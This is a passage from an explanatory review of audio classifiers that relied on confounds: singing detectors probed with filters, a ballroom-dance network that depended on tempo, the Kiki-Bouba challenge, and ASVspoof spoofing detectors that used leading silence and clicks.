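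But random filters do not fully answer the objection, because trying enough of them is still a search for the worst case. Suppose a detector labels 90 of 100 excerpts correctly, and any new filter has a one-in-twenty chance of changing its answer on an excerpt. If researchers apply one random filter to each excerpt, the detector should still get about 86 right. If they deflate the score for ten rounds, only about

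90 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 54

stay right, which is close to chance. The detector would look fine in the first test and useless in the second.

The real systems were probably more sensitive than this, but perhaps not hugely. On MSD24k, about ten rounds of inflation raised the F1 of SVMBFFs from roughly 85% to between 93% and 99%. If the gap between F1 and 100% roughly tracks the number of errors, each round corrected about 7% to 24% of the remaining errors.

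The broadest claim by Gouyon and colleagues is that the original scores are not valid indicators of how well the systems perform. They define a system's true performance as its average over all recordings from the same source. Filters chosen by looking at the system's answers do not produce a random sample from that source, so a deflated score cannot show that the original score misestimated that average. The inflated and deflated scores do show that the system's answer on many excerpts depends on frequency balance, even though anyone can still hear whether there is a singer in the filtered audio.

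A more convincing test would apply one fixed change to every recording, without looking at the answers.

### Small changes of tuning

Qin and Lerch (2019) ran this kind of test with pitch in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*. Most Western instruments tune to a standard in which the A above middle C is 440 Hz, and neighbouring notes are a semitone apart, or about 6% in frequency. Recordings can differ from this standard by a quarter-tone or more, for example because musicians use historical instruments or prefer a different sound, or because the temperature of the room affects the tuning. These differences in tuning should not change a song's genre.

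Qin and Lerch retrained someone else's music-tagging neural network to recognise genres, once on GTZAN and once on FMA-small, a collection of 8,000 excerpts in eight genres. They raised or lowered the pitch of all the test recordings by up to five semitones, with four to six steps per semitone, without changing the tempo. They used commercial music-production software and checked with its developers that it did not favour particular shifts.

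Accuracy was highest on the original recordings, at 88.0% for GTZAN and 61.9% for FMA-small. It tended to fall as the shift grew, as expected, since large shifts make voices and instruments sound unnatural. But accuracy peaked at or near each whole semitone and dipped in between, so the network classified recordings shifted by one semitone more accurately than the same recordings shifted by half a semitone.

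Shifting by a whole semitone moves every note onto another standard note, but shifting by half a semitone puts the notes between standard ones, at pitches few training recordings would use. The network was therefore sensitive to tuning. The effect was strong for pop, slight for rock and absent for jazz. Qin and Lerch suggest that this is because electronic instruments usually default to 440 Hz, while players tune acoustic instruments themselves, so the training data for acoustic genres contain more varied tunings.

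Retraining the network on pitch-shifted recordings removed the peaks and dips. Many researchers already add pitch-shifted copies to their training data, but they usually shift by whole semitones, which would leave the gaps between notes as empty as before.

The adversarial objection is weak here because nobody searched for shifts that would make the network fail. It is less clear that the network was a horse. It might have used tuning to identify genres, which could work if, for instance, pop recordings kept to 440 Hz more closely than blues recordings did. Or it might have used relevant patterns of notes but, because its training was too narrow, never learned to handle pitches between those in the training recordings. Retraining on shifted recordings would fix either problem, but researchers could tell them apart by measuring how well tuning alone predicts the labels.

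### Whether filtered recordings are too unlike the training data

The other main objection to the filtering studies involves the same ambiguity. As with the filtered GTZAN recordings, the systems had not been trained on songs with odd gaps in their spectrum, so they might have made errors only because the songs were unfamiliar.

Gouyon and colleagues anticipated this and measured how different the filtered test sets were. They trained simple classifiers to tell short windows of training music from short windows of test music. If the best classifier puts a share e₁ of the training windows and a share e₂ of the test windows in the wrong group, the difference between the two sets is

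d = 2(1 − e₁ − e₂).

This measure is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it separates the sets perfectly. After adding a margin for the limited sample, the researchers got values between 0.24 and 0.40 for ordinary test sets and between 0.26 and 0.39 for filtered ones. By this measure, filtering usually made no difference. The exception was the deflated version of MSD24k, which scored 0.39, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for ordinary test sets from the same collection.

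The check is reassuring but weak. The classifiers were linear, so they might have missed subtler differences. They also compared whole test sets, in which many excerpts were unfiltered. In an inflated set, only the excerpts that the system originally got wrong are filtered. A few very unusual recordings in such a set might barely change the overall figure.

Listeners have no trouble with the filtered recordings, even if they are unusual. So if a system can't handle them, the range of recordings it can handle depends on something other than singing. The system may have learned to use frequency balance because it happened to go with singing in the training data, which would make it a horse. Or it may have learned to detect voices, but from too few kinds of recording to do so reliably.

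Training on filtered recordings would help to separate these explanations. If a retrained singing detector scored as well as before on the original test and kept its score under new filters, the music probably contained enough relevant information, and more varied training recordings would be a good remedy. If its score on the original test fell sharply, the original detector had probably depended on the frequency balance. In 2012, Sturm was sceptical of this remedy for genre, because every recording has already been filtered in some way and it was unclear how more filtering would teach a system about genre. Gouyon and colleagues suggested trying it two years later.

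### What a failed test proves

A system that fails a filtering test uses something that the filter changed, at least for the excerpts where its answer changed, but the test does not identify what that is. Gouyon and colleagues think their systems probably learned a confound that went with singing in all three collections, but they did not identify it. A system that fails may still use the voice, combining it with other cues and changing its answer when one of them changes.

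The study also does not estimate how often these systems would fail in everyday use. Gouyon and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three collections and to whether the scores are evidence of an ability to recognise singing in them. Whether failure matters also depends on what the system is for. Sturm says any method that works may be fine for a musical water fountain, or for a robot that only has to seem to recognise emotion in music. A musicologist tracing stylistic influences through an archive probably needs a system that uses musically meaningful criteria.

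Passing the test proves even less, because a system may rely on a confound that the chosen change does not affect. These filters do not alter a song's timing, so a system that relies only on tempo could pass with a perfect score. Researchers would have to stretch or compress the recordings in time to detect such a system.

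## Dance-music classification that depended on tempo

Sturm's *The "Horse" Inside* examines a system that sorted ballroom music into dances, supposedly by rhythm, and labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. But speeding up a Cha cha by about 3% was often enough to make the system label it a Tango. Filters that change only the balance of frequencies could not have exposed this dependence on tempo.

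### The dataset and its task

The BALLROOM dataset contains 698 excerpts of about 30 seconds each, which researchers downloaded around 2004 from a website for ballroom dancers. The website sorted them into eight dances: Cha cha, Jive, Quickstep, Rumba, Samba, Tango, Waltz and Viennese Waltz. Sturm merged the two waltzes, which left seven labels ranging from 60 excerpts (Jive) to 175 (Waltz). He used 492 excerpts for training and 206 for testing.

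Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer (2004) collected the excerpts for *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns*, to test whether particular rhythmic patterns are typical of particular genres. A rhythmic pattern is the order and stress of the notes in a bar, regardless of tempo. For example, one typical Cha cha pattern and one typical Rumba pattern both consist of three quarter notes and two eighth notes, but in a different order.

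Dixon and colleagues measured how the loudness of each excerpt typically rose and fell over a bar. They then rescaled every bar to the same length, which removed the tempo. With these patterns alone, their best classifier got 50% of the labels right, compared with 16% for always giving the most common label. Adding the tempo and other timing measurements raised accuracy to 96%.

### How well tempo does alone

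Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*, gave a nearest-neighbour classifier only the tempo of each excerpt, in beats per minute (BPM), as listed on the website. It got 82.3% of the labels right. Tempo contains no information about the pattern of notes, yet it classified the excerpts much better than the patterns themselves did.

This kind of test is a single-feature baseline. Researchers train a classifier on only the suspected confound and measure how much of the ground truth it reproduces. A high score shows that a system could do well by using the confound, but not that any particular system uses it.

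However, accuracy fell to 51.7% when Gouyon and colleagues used software to estimate the tempo from the audio, largely because the estimates were often half or twice the correct tempo.

Sturm repeated the tempo-only test with his own training and test sets. The classifier again did well but confused dances with similar tempi. He then multiplied the tempi by a factor for each dance, as if someone were tapping a foot twice as fast to a Rumba and half as fast to a Quickstep. Applying his factors to the official competition tempi shows why this helps:

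| Dance | Official tempo (BPM) | Factor | Adjusted tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese Waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

Before the adjustment, Samba overlapped in tempo with Rumba, Cha cha with Tango, and Jive with Viennese Waltz. Afterwards, only the two waltzes overlapped, and they share a label. With the adjusted tempi, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored about as well as the deep network.

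This comparison favors the tempo-only classifier because Sturm used the correct label to choose each factor. A real system would have to decide whether to count at half, normal or double speed without knowing the dance, and it might need some information about the rhythm to do so.

BALLROOM has other shortcuts besides tempo. Only the Tangos have a bandoneon, a kind of concertina, and only the Sambas have whistles. A program that recognised instruments could probably score well without using rhythm or tempo.

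### What the network receives

*A Deep Learning Approach to Rhythm Modelling with Applications* (Pikrakis, 2013) presented the deep network's design as a way to model the rhythm of recordings. In 2013 it won the Latin genre category of MIREX, an annual contest for music software, with an accuracy of 77.6%. The contest's recordings are not public, so Sturm trained a network of the same design on BALLROOM. The system is called DeSPerF, for deep learning with spectral periodicity features.

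These features measure how regularly a sound repeats:

1. Take ten seconds of music and compute 13 MFCCs every 5 milliseconds.
2. Compare this sequence with a copy of itself delayed by 5 milliseconds, then 10, and so on up to 4 seconds. If the music repeats every half second, the copy delayed by half a second will be a close match.
3. Turn the 800 comparisons into 800 numbers between 0 and 1, with high values where the match is better than at nearby delays.

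The network labels each ten-second segment of a recording from the segment's 800 numbers, and the most common label is assigned to the whole recording. For one waltz at 180 BPM, the numbers peak about every third of a second, the length of a beat, and the highest peaks are about a second apart, the length of a bar.

The comparison in the second step combines all 13 MFCCs into one distance, which discards most of the information about instruments. The features are also too coarse to capture melody or harmony. The network therefore has to rely on timing, which could mean rhythmic patterns, tempo or both.

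The delays are in seconds, not beats, so any change of tempo moves the peaks. The peak for one beat is at 0.5 seconds at 120 BPM and at 0.476 seconds at 126 BPM, about five places earlier in the list of 800 numbers. Even a network that had learned rhythmic patterns might fail after such a change if it had trained on each pattern at only one tempo. Sturm's experiments therefore needed to show more than sensitivity to tempo.

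### Changing the tempo of real recordings

In the first of five experiments, Sturm changed the pitch of the test recordings without changing their tempo, and vice versa. As in the filtering studies, he lowered and raised the system's score, here by increasing the change to each recording in steps of 1% until the system's answer switched between right and wrong.

Pitch shifts of up to 16% made little difference, but tempo changes of at most 6% could raise the score to 100% or lower it to chance. These changes moved the 16 recordings that the system had got wrong towards the usual tempo of their dance, and generally moved the 190 that it had got right away from it.

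The system mislabelled twelve Cha chas, usually as Tango, after they were sped up by an average of only 3.7 BPM. For a Cha cha at 124 BPM, this is a 3% increase, which shortens each beat by 14 milliseconds. *A Tempo-Insensitive Representation of Rhythmic Patterns*, by Jensen, Christensen and Jensen, describes a 3% change of tempo as hardly noticeable. The faster version, at 127.7 BPM, is also still within the official tempo limits for a Cha cha.

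This search had only about a dozen possible changes per recording, far fewer than the searches with filters, but the adversarial objection still partly applies. The fourth experiment mostly avoids it. Sturm stretched all 206 test recordings by the same 32 amounts, from 15% shorter to 15% longer, without looking at the system's answers. The system still labelled 66% of the stretched Waltzes correctly, but only about 47% of the Cha chas and less than half of the recordings of every other dance.

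Sturm also looked for tempi at which the system gave every recording of a dance the same label. He found five such ranges for the Cha chas in the test set:

| Tempo of the stretched Cha chas (BPM) | Label for all of them |
|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Samba |
| 155.75–157 | Waltz |

Stretching a recording leaves the order and stress of its notes unchanged, so the pattern typical of a Cha cha was not enough for the system to recognise one. Tempo alone did not determine the label either, since Sturm found no tempo at which all the test recordings got the same one. The system labelled Cha chas as Sambas at 145 BPM, which is not close to the official Samba tempo, even after halving or doubling.

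### Noise bursts and random drum patterns

The other three experiments used synthetic sounds. For the second, Sturm made 200 recordings, each repeating a short burst of noise at a steady rate between 50 and 260 bursts per minute. They all have the same trivial rhythm and differ only in tempo.

The system still labelled many of them with high confidence, and the label depended on the rate. The rates it labelled as Jive, Quickstep and Tango matched the tempi of those dances in the training data, including half and double those tempi. For Cha cha and Rumba, only double the tempo matched, and for Samba, only half. Sturm had used the same multiples for these three dances in his tempo-only classifier, which makes the adjustment look less arbitrary.

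The third experiment added a stress to every second, third or fourth burst. Waltz is the only label in BALLROOM with three beats to a bar, so a system that recognised rhythm should have favoured Waltz when every third burst was stressed. The tested system did not, and most of its labels stayed the same wherever the stresses fell.

Finally, Sturm generated random drum patterns to see which the system would classify as typical of a dance. To make it easy to get Jive, he used drums common in that dance, four beats to a bar, a stressed bass drum on the first beat, and tempi from 168 to 176 BPM. Everything else was random. Of 6,020 recordings, the system labelled 447 with maximum confidence: 128 as Jive, 122 as Waltz, 79 as Tango, and the rest as the other four dances. Sturm found it hard to hear any resemblance to those dances.

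All these recordings were at the official tempo for Jive, so the system must have told them apart by something other than the tempo a listener would count. A random pattern of hits creates many regular intervals besides the beat, and the network was probably responding to some of those. This fits Sturm's conclusion, since he describes the cue only as closely related to tempo. *A closer look at deep learning neural networks* (Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis, 2014), an earlier study of the system, had also traced its high score to the link between tempo and labels. It was the first paper to question the system's success, and Pikrakis, who had designed the network, was a co-author.

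Noise bursts and random drumming have the same weakness as Sturm's random loops, because the system might just be overconfident about unfamiliar sounds. The stretched recordings are better evidence because they are still recognisable dance music.

### Whether tempo is a fair cue

Tempo helps distinguish ballroom dances. Competitions set limits on it, and Dixon and colleagues call it one of the most important features for determining the dance. Calling a system a horse for using tempo can therefore seem unfair.

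Sturm has four replies to this defence:

- Researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo as separate, as Dixon and colleagues did when they rescaled every bar to the same length.
- The official tempi determine which music a competition will accept, not which style a piece belongs to. Several BALLROOM recordings fall outside the limits.
- The defence moves the target after the shot. The original aim was to learn rhythmic patterns, not to label ballroom music by any means available.
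- Someone who wants to find or compose music with a certain rhythmic pattern would get little help from this system.

The second reply is well founded. According to Dixon and colleagues, the Rumbas in BALLROOM range from 73 to 145 BPM, although the official range is only 100 to 108.

The third point is less secure than Sturm suggests. Dixon and colleagues described their experiment as genre classification and added tempo to reach 96% accuracy. Gouyon and Dixon, in *Dance Music Classification*, built a system that used tempo to choose between specialised classifiers. The dataset's creators apparently accepted tempo as a legitimate cue for identifying the dance, even if rhythmic patterns interested them more. But Pikrakis presented his own system as a model of rhythm, and it is a horse for that task.

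Sturm's last reply is the strongest because it does not depend on what anyone originally intended. The system might still be good enough to suggest a dance for a song, but the official tempo ranges for Cha cha and Tango overlap between 124 and 128 BPM, so dancers need something besides tempo to tell them apart at those speeds.

Researchers can also design a test in which tempo does not help. In 2009, Jensen and colleagues compared several measures of rhythmic similarity on BALLROOM, using each in a nearest-neighbour classifier. They then repeated the test, ignoring any training song that shared the test song's dance and had a tempo within 4% of its tempo. Their own measure, designed to tolerate small changes of tempo, scored slightly below the best one on the first test but clearly above the others on the second.

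This second test is harsher than removing the confound because it keeps songs of other dances at the same tempo. A program that relies on tempo will tend to pick one of those songs and may do worse than guessing. The test does show which measures can recognise a dance at an unfamiliar speed. Jensen and colleagues had to leave out Viennese Waltzes because their tempi were all within 5% of each other.

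### The same design on Latin music

The contest that Pikrakis's design won used the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times the size of BALLROOM and has ten genres, including salsa, bachata and tango. Two experienced dance teachers chose the recordings according to how people dance to them. Genre and tempo seem less closely linked in this dataset than in BALLROOM, so tempo is a less likely explanation for the winning score.

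In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015) rebuilt the winning system on this dataset and changed the tempo of the recordings. Changes of at most 6% again greatly raised or lowered the score. They concluded that the system was using some property of absolute time, meaning intervals in seconds rather than beats.

This result makes sensitivity to tempo harder to interpret. On BALLROOM, the tempo-only classifier shows that tempo was a powerful shortcut, and the tests with stretched recordings and noise bursts suggest that the network used something close to it. On the Latin music, the network may have used a different confound, or it may have learned relevant patterns at too few speeds to recognise them when the tempo changed. In 2016 Sturm still could not identify the cue, and argued that nobody should credit the system with musical knowledge until a valid experiment had demonstrated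 it.

Retraining could help here, as with the filtered recordings. For BALLROOM, Sturm suggested stretching the training recordings to many tempos or giving every recording the same tempo, but he did not try either. He also warned that a retrained system might switch to another irrelevant cue.

The contest also had problems. *¿El Caballo Viejo?* notes that two of the groups into which the organisers divided the recordings lacked examples of two genres. Genre labels may also be a poor test of rhythm recognition. *From Genre Classification to Rhythm Similarity*, a detailed study of one rhythm classifier, calls the relationship between rhythmic similarity and genre "tenuous". If so, a system that recognised rhythm very well might still get a mediocre score.

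### Composing the test music

Researchers working with real music have to discover what separates the labels after someone else has chosen the recordings. In *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge* (2014), Sturm and Collins proposed that researchers write the rules themselves. A computer program composes music in two invented genres, Kiki and Bouba, named after a spiky and a rounded shape from psychology experiments. The program's code defines each genre, so the correct labels are always known.

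Kiki has percussive sounds and little echo, and alternates between passages that speed up and chaotic sections that Sturm and Collins call "freak outs". Bouba is a slow, steady chorale with conventional harmony and a lot of echo. Pieces last 40 to 60 seconds and have no copyright restrictions, and the program can compose about one per second.

The challenge has four tasks:

- Discover from unlabelled recordings that there are two genres, and what distinguishes them.
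- Identify a recording as Kiki, Bouba or neither.
- Recognise features of Kiki or Bouba in real music, such as Bouba's slow, plodding rhythm in a jazz funeral march.
- Compose new music in either genre, using rules that a musician would find meaningful.

Sturm and Collins showed that a system can be a horse even when the labels are perfect. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 500 pieces, using only how often the waveform crossed zero and how much that rate varied. It classified another 500 pieces without a mistake. They rejected it as a solution because the rate of zero crossings is only loosely related to anything a listener would use to describe the music.

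Kiki and Bouba differ in almost every respect, so a classifier has even more ways to tell them apart than it does with BALLROOM's dances. But researchers can change the rules and generate new pieces, and the program can already make hybrids of the two genres, called Bouki and Kiba. If researchers gave Bouba's slow chorale the bright, percussive sounds of Kiki, they could see which features a classifier relied on. The zero-crossing classifier would also fail the second task as stated, because it has to answer either Kiki or Bouba, even for a piece in neither genre, such as a twelve-bar blues.

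Success with two artificial genres may be poor evidence of success with real music. Sturm and Collins agree that a finished Kiki-Bouba classifier would probably be useless for anything else, but they argue that researchers should first show that their methods can solve a simple problem by relevant means. They had not yet found an acceptable solution themselves. The proposal's weakness is that it has no agreed way to decide when a system's means are relevant. Researchers would still need interventions like Sturm's to find out how a successful system worked, though they would know exactly which musical properties they had changed.

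## Fake-speech detectors that measured silence: ASVspoof 2017 to 2021

Researchers building fake-speech datasets have to make the fakes themselves, much as Sturm and Collins composed the music for Kiki-Bouba. Real and fake recordings therefore go through different processes, and a detector can use any side effect of those processes as a cue. In one of the most widely used datasets, a program given only the length of the silence at the start of each recording can separate real from fake speech with an equal error rate (EER) of 15%.

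Researchers first developed fake-speech detectors mainly to protect automatic speaker verification, which banks and other services use to check a person's identity by voice. An attacker can replay a recording of a customer, generate speech in the customer's voice from text (text-to-speech), or make another person's speech sound like the customer's (voice conversion). All three are forms of spoofing, while speech recorded from a live person is called "bona fide". A spoofing detector, or countermeasure, classifies a recording as spoofed or bona fide.

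### How the ASVspoof challenges make their data

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges that began in 2015. The organisers publish labelled recordings for training and development. Teams score a separate evaluation set without seeing its labels, and the organisers calculate the error rates.

The 2017 challenge was about replayed speech. The organisers took bona fide recordings of short fixed phrases, such as "OK Google", from the RedDots collection. They played these through loudspeakers and re-recorded them, using 26 playback devices, 25 recording devices and 26 acoustic environments, according to *Discriminate natural versus loudspeaker emitted speech* (2019).

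*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes the next dataset, which has two parts. "Physical access" simulates replay attacks on a fixed microphone, such as one on a warehouse door. "Logical access" contains speech made with text-to-speech and voice conversion, which an attacker could feed directly into a telephone banking system. The real voices come from VCTK, a collection of English speech from 107 people, recorded in a room built to absorb echoes.

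For logical access, the training set has 2,580 bona fide recordings and 22,800 spoofed ones made with six algorithms. The evaluation set has 7,355 bona fide and 63,882 spoofed recordings. Eleven of its thirteen algorithms are absent from the training set, so a good score should mean that a detector can detect unfamiliar attacks.

In 2021 the organisers released new evaluation data but required teams to train on the 2019 recordings. They sent logical access recordings through real telephone and internet call networks and recorded replay attacks in nine real rooms (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*). They also added a deepfake task, with compressed audio like that on social media. Some of the deepfake task's recordings came from voice conversion challenges held in 2018 and 2020.

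### Clicks, tones and silence in ASVspoof 2017

Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, found that some bona fide recordings in the first release of the 2017 data began with a run of exact zeros, which the replayed versions lacked. Detectors relied on this difference, and the organisers released a corrected version 2.0.

Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, then inspected every training and development recording in the corrected version. More than 60 papers had used the dataset by then, but none had tried to explain why detectors did well on it. In the training set, they found several differences between the two classes:

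| At the start of the recording | Bona fide | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| No speech in the first 0.3 seconds | 60% | 31% |
| A short click | 36% | 2% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of exact zeros | 19% | None |
| A telephone keypad tone | None | 46% |

The keypad tones came from the replay procedure. To save work, the organisers joined many utterances into one long recording, separated by tones, and replayed it. They then used the tones to split the recording back into utterances, but some of the tone sound remained in the clips.

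Chettri and colleagues trained five detectors on the unaltered data and edited the test recordings to see which differences mattered. The best detector, a neural network modelled on the 2017 winner, had an EER of 10.7% on the evaluation set. The others scored between 13.4% and 15.6%.

Cutting the keypad tone out of spoofed recordings changed at most about 2% of any detector's correct answers. The detectors hardly used the tone, although it alone could have identified nearly half the spoofed training recordings with no false alarms. Perhaps the replay equipment had left enough other traces for them to use.

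The clicks mattered more. When the researchers cut the first tenth of a second from bona fide evaluation recordings that began with a click, the best detector rejected 23% of those it had previously accepted. The other four rejected 7% to 12%. The best detector was probably more sensitive because it repeated short recordings to fill four seconds, which could turn one click into several.

Removing everything before and after the utterance had the largest effect. The best detector had wrongly rejected 139 of the 1,298 bona fide evaluation recordings, and without that audio it wrongly rejected 658, more than half.

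Finally, the researchers copied a click from one genuine training recording and added it to the start of spoofed ones. The best detector then accepted 4,909 more of the 12,008 spoofed evaluation recordings than it had without the click. This showed that the click alone could make the detector accept a spoofed recording, much as Pfungst's deliberate movements alone could make the horse answer.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on recordings without the surrounding non-speech and tested them on recordings trimmed in the same way. The EERs of the five detectors rose by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, with the best one going from 10.7% to 14.6%. A sixth detector, which judged each short frame separately, improved from 29.0% to 15.9%. So although the original detectors had come to depend on easier cues in the non-speech, the speech itself contained enough information to detect replay fairly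 well, presumably because loudspeakers and rooms change the sound of a voice.

Retraining also made the best detector harder to fool. On trimmed recordings with a click added to the front, its EER fell from 36% to 18%. The second-best detector improved only slightly, from 22.6% to 21.0%.

ASVspoof 2017 remains in use. *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling* (2026) uses it as its main benchmark for replay attacks.

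### Telling real from fake by the length of the silence

The logical access part of ASVspoof 2019 has a simpler cue. In its evaluation set, the median bona fide recording begins with 0.77 seconds of silence and the median spoofed one with 0.05 seconds, according to Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*

Suppose four bona fide recordings begin with 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 seconds of silence, and four spoofed ones with 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 seconds. A detector that ignores the speech and accepts any recording with more than 0.4 seconds of initial silence wrongly rejects one bona fide recording and accepts one spoofed recording. Both error rates are 25%, so its EER is 25%.

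Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, ran this test on the real data. They trained a small neural network whose only input was the duration of the leading silence. It had an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set, where random guessing would give 50%. They also report this as an accuracy of up to 85%, but about 90% of the recordings are spoofed, so a program that always answered "spoofed" would be right more often.

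To find out whether ordinary detectors use this shortcut, Müller and colleagues trained three full detectors with and without the silence at both ends of each recording. The development set contains the same six attacks as the training set, while most of the attacks in the evaluation set are new. The EERs were as follows:

| Detector | Development, untrimmed | Development, trimmed | Evaluation, untrimmed | Evaluation, trimmed |
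|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

On the evaluation set, all three detectors given trimmed audio did worse than the small network given only the length of the silence. They still did well on familiar attacks, so the speech contained useful traces of the algorithms that made it, but what they learned from those traces did not carry over well to new algorithms. The length of the silence remained a useful cue because most of the new algorithms also left the silence out. This probably explains much of the detectors' apparent ability to handle unfamiliar attacks on untrimmed audio.

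Müller and colleagues also gave the detectors a random 2.4-second slice of each untrimmed recording, so the silence was only sometimes available. The EERs on the evaluation set were again high, at 19% to 25%. Giving the detectors the exact duration of the silence didn't improve their scores, presumably because they could already measure it.

Trimming only the evaluation recordings hurt performance even more, raising the recurrent network's EER from about 7% to 35%. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the researchers trained it on trimmed recordings.

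### Why synthetic speech has less silence

People recording a sentence usually leave a short silence before and after speaking. A text-to-speech system starts from text that doesn't specify these silences. Developers also tend to trim silence from the training recordings, because gaps of arbitrary length make training harder. Voice conversion starts from an existing recording and usually keeps its timing, including the silence.

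Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, measured the consequences for each attack. They divided each recording into frames of 10 milliseconds and calculated the proportion of silence,

P = silent frames / all frames.

This includes pauses between words as well as silence at the ends. P averages about 0.4 for bona fide speech. Zhang and colleagues used P alone to separate bona fide speech from each of the thirteen attacks in the evaluation set. The EER was between 0.2% and 7.9% for the ten attacks that involve text-to-speech, and 46% or 47%, close to chance, for the three that use only voice conversion.

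The content of the silence can also be a cue. In a real recording, the quiet parts contain breathing, small mouth noises and the background sound of the room. Some generators leave these out, and others distort them. To separate content from duration, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested three detectors on differently edited versions of the data. They replaced the silence with zeros, which keeps its duration but removes its content. They also masked the speech and kept only the silence, and in a third version they cut out all the silence and joined the remaining speech together. The EERs on the evaluation set were:

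| Detector | Unedited | Silence replaced by zeros | Speech masked | Silence cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 20.1% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 4.7% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 21.0% |

All three detectors did better with only the silence than with only the speech. The comparison is not quite fair, because masking the speech preserves a recording's rhythm, while cutting out the silence destroys it and creates unnatural joins. With a coarser method of cutting that left more of the silence in place, SENet had an EER of 8.7% instead of 20.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the remaining silence, though coarser cutting may also do less damage to the speech.

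In the masked recordings, the content of the silence helped to detect voice conversion. With only the silence, SENet had EERs of 6% to 20% on the three voice conversion attacks, where the proportion of silence had been nearly useless.

Removing the silence hurt text-to-speech detection most. Even after retraining, AASIST's EER on one attack rose from 1.2% to 46%. That attack used Tacotron 2, an advanced system whose speech apparently had few other flaws the detector could use. AASIST's EER on the voice conversion attacks stayed below 5%.

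### The hidden test in ASVspoof 2021

By 2021 the organisers knew that detectors might be using silence, so they included a test for this without telling the teams. For each of the three tasks, they randomly selected recordings and used software to remove everything it classified as non-speech. The teams scored these subsets along with the rest of the evaluation data, but the results did not affect the rankings.

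Liu and colleagues compared the ten leading entries in each task on the ordinary and hidden recordings. In the logical access and deepfake tasks, the entries did substantially worse on recordings without non-speech segments, and their performance dropped more on text-to-speech than on voice conversion, as one would expect from Zhang's measurements.

The replay entries also did notably worse, although replaying a recording does not change the length of its silences. The organisers had also shortened any leading or trailing non-speech longer than 0.3 seconds. The replay detectors were probably using the content of the quiet parts, such as background noise that had passed through a loudspeaker, or they may have performed badly on the shortened recordings.

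The deepfake task had another surprise. On a smaller set that teams could use to check their progress, 23 of the 33 entries had EERs below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the main evaluation set, every entry exceeded 15%. This set included recordings from the voice conversion challenges, so Liu and colleagues split the results according to the source of the bona fide speech. They also calculated how well the proportion of non-speech alone would do. In each row of the table, the spoofed recordings come from all sources:

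| Source of bona fide speech | EER of the best entry | EER of non-speech proportion alone |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 17.0% | 51.1% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 23.4% | 44.2% |

The best entry hardly ever confused the ASVspoof speakers with fakes, even fakes from an unfamiliar source. It had difficulty with unfamiliar real people, whose recordings contained less silence than the bona fide speech it had trained on. The proportion of non-speech separated real ASVspoof speech from real speech in the 2018 challenge with an EER of 12%.

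Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors had partly learned to recognise bona fide speech by the silence typical of ASVspoof. Performance does not match the proportion of non-speech exactly, since the best entry did worse on the 2018 speakers than on the 2020 ones, the opposite of what that proportion would suggest. The sources also differ in speakers and recording conditions, so silence is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

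Researchers now use the hidden subsets as a stricter test of new detectors. For example, *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses them to test detectors trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data.

### Whether silence is a fair cue

Text-to-speech systems often leave out the silence around speech, so its absence is a real trace of how they work. On this view, a detector that relies on missing silence is not a horse.

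Müller and colleagues accept part of this argument, as do Liu and colleagues. Both groups think the content of silence can be a legitimate cue, because a generator may not be able to imitate breathing and background noise perfectly. But they reject the duration of silence as a cue, because it depends mostly on how the dataset was prepared.

In other datasets, the duration of silence doesn't separate real from fake speech in the same way. Elabid and Arar trained a simple classifier on measurements of silence from ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. Its EER was between 49% and 58%, which is about chance or worse. In that collection, the median real recording has no leading silence, while the median fake has 0.24 seconds. The amount of silence can differ between datasets even for the same kind of generator. Zhang and colleagues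 found that speech from a Tacotron 2 system in another collection had about as much silence as real speech.

Duration is also very easy to change. Tempo was a debatable cue for ballroom dances partly because nobody had a reason to disguise it, but people do try to fool spoofing detectors. When Zhang and colleagues added silence from real recordings to the ends of fake ones, the EERs of their three detectors rose to between 16% and 25%. A detector that relies on silence may also reject honest users, because many speech systems remove silence automatically.

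There is stronger evidence that detectors relied on the content of silence than on its duration, but the distinction does not fully explain the results. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on the 2019 data and tested them on ASVspoof 2015. SENet's EER was 45%, but it fell to 13% when they replaced the silence with zeros in both training and testing. Zeros leave the duration unchanged, so SENet must have been relying on something in the content of the 2019 silence that did not apply to the older recordings. With the same change, LCNN improved by less than a percentage point and AASIST stayed at about 2%.

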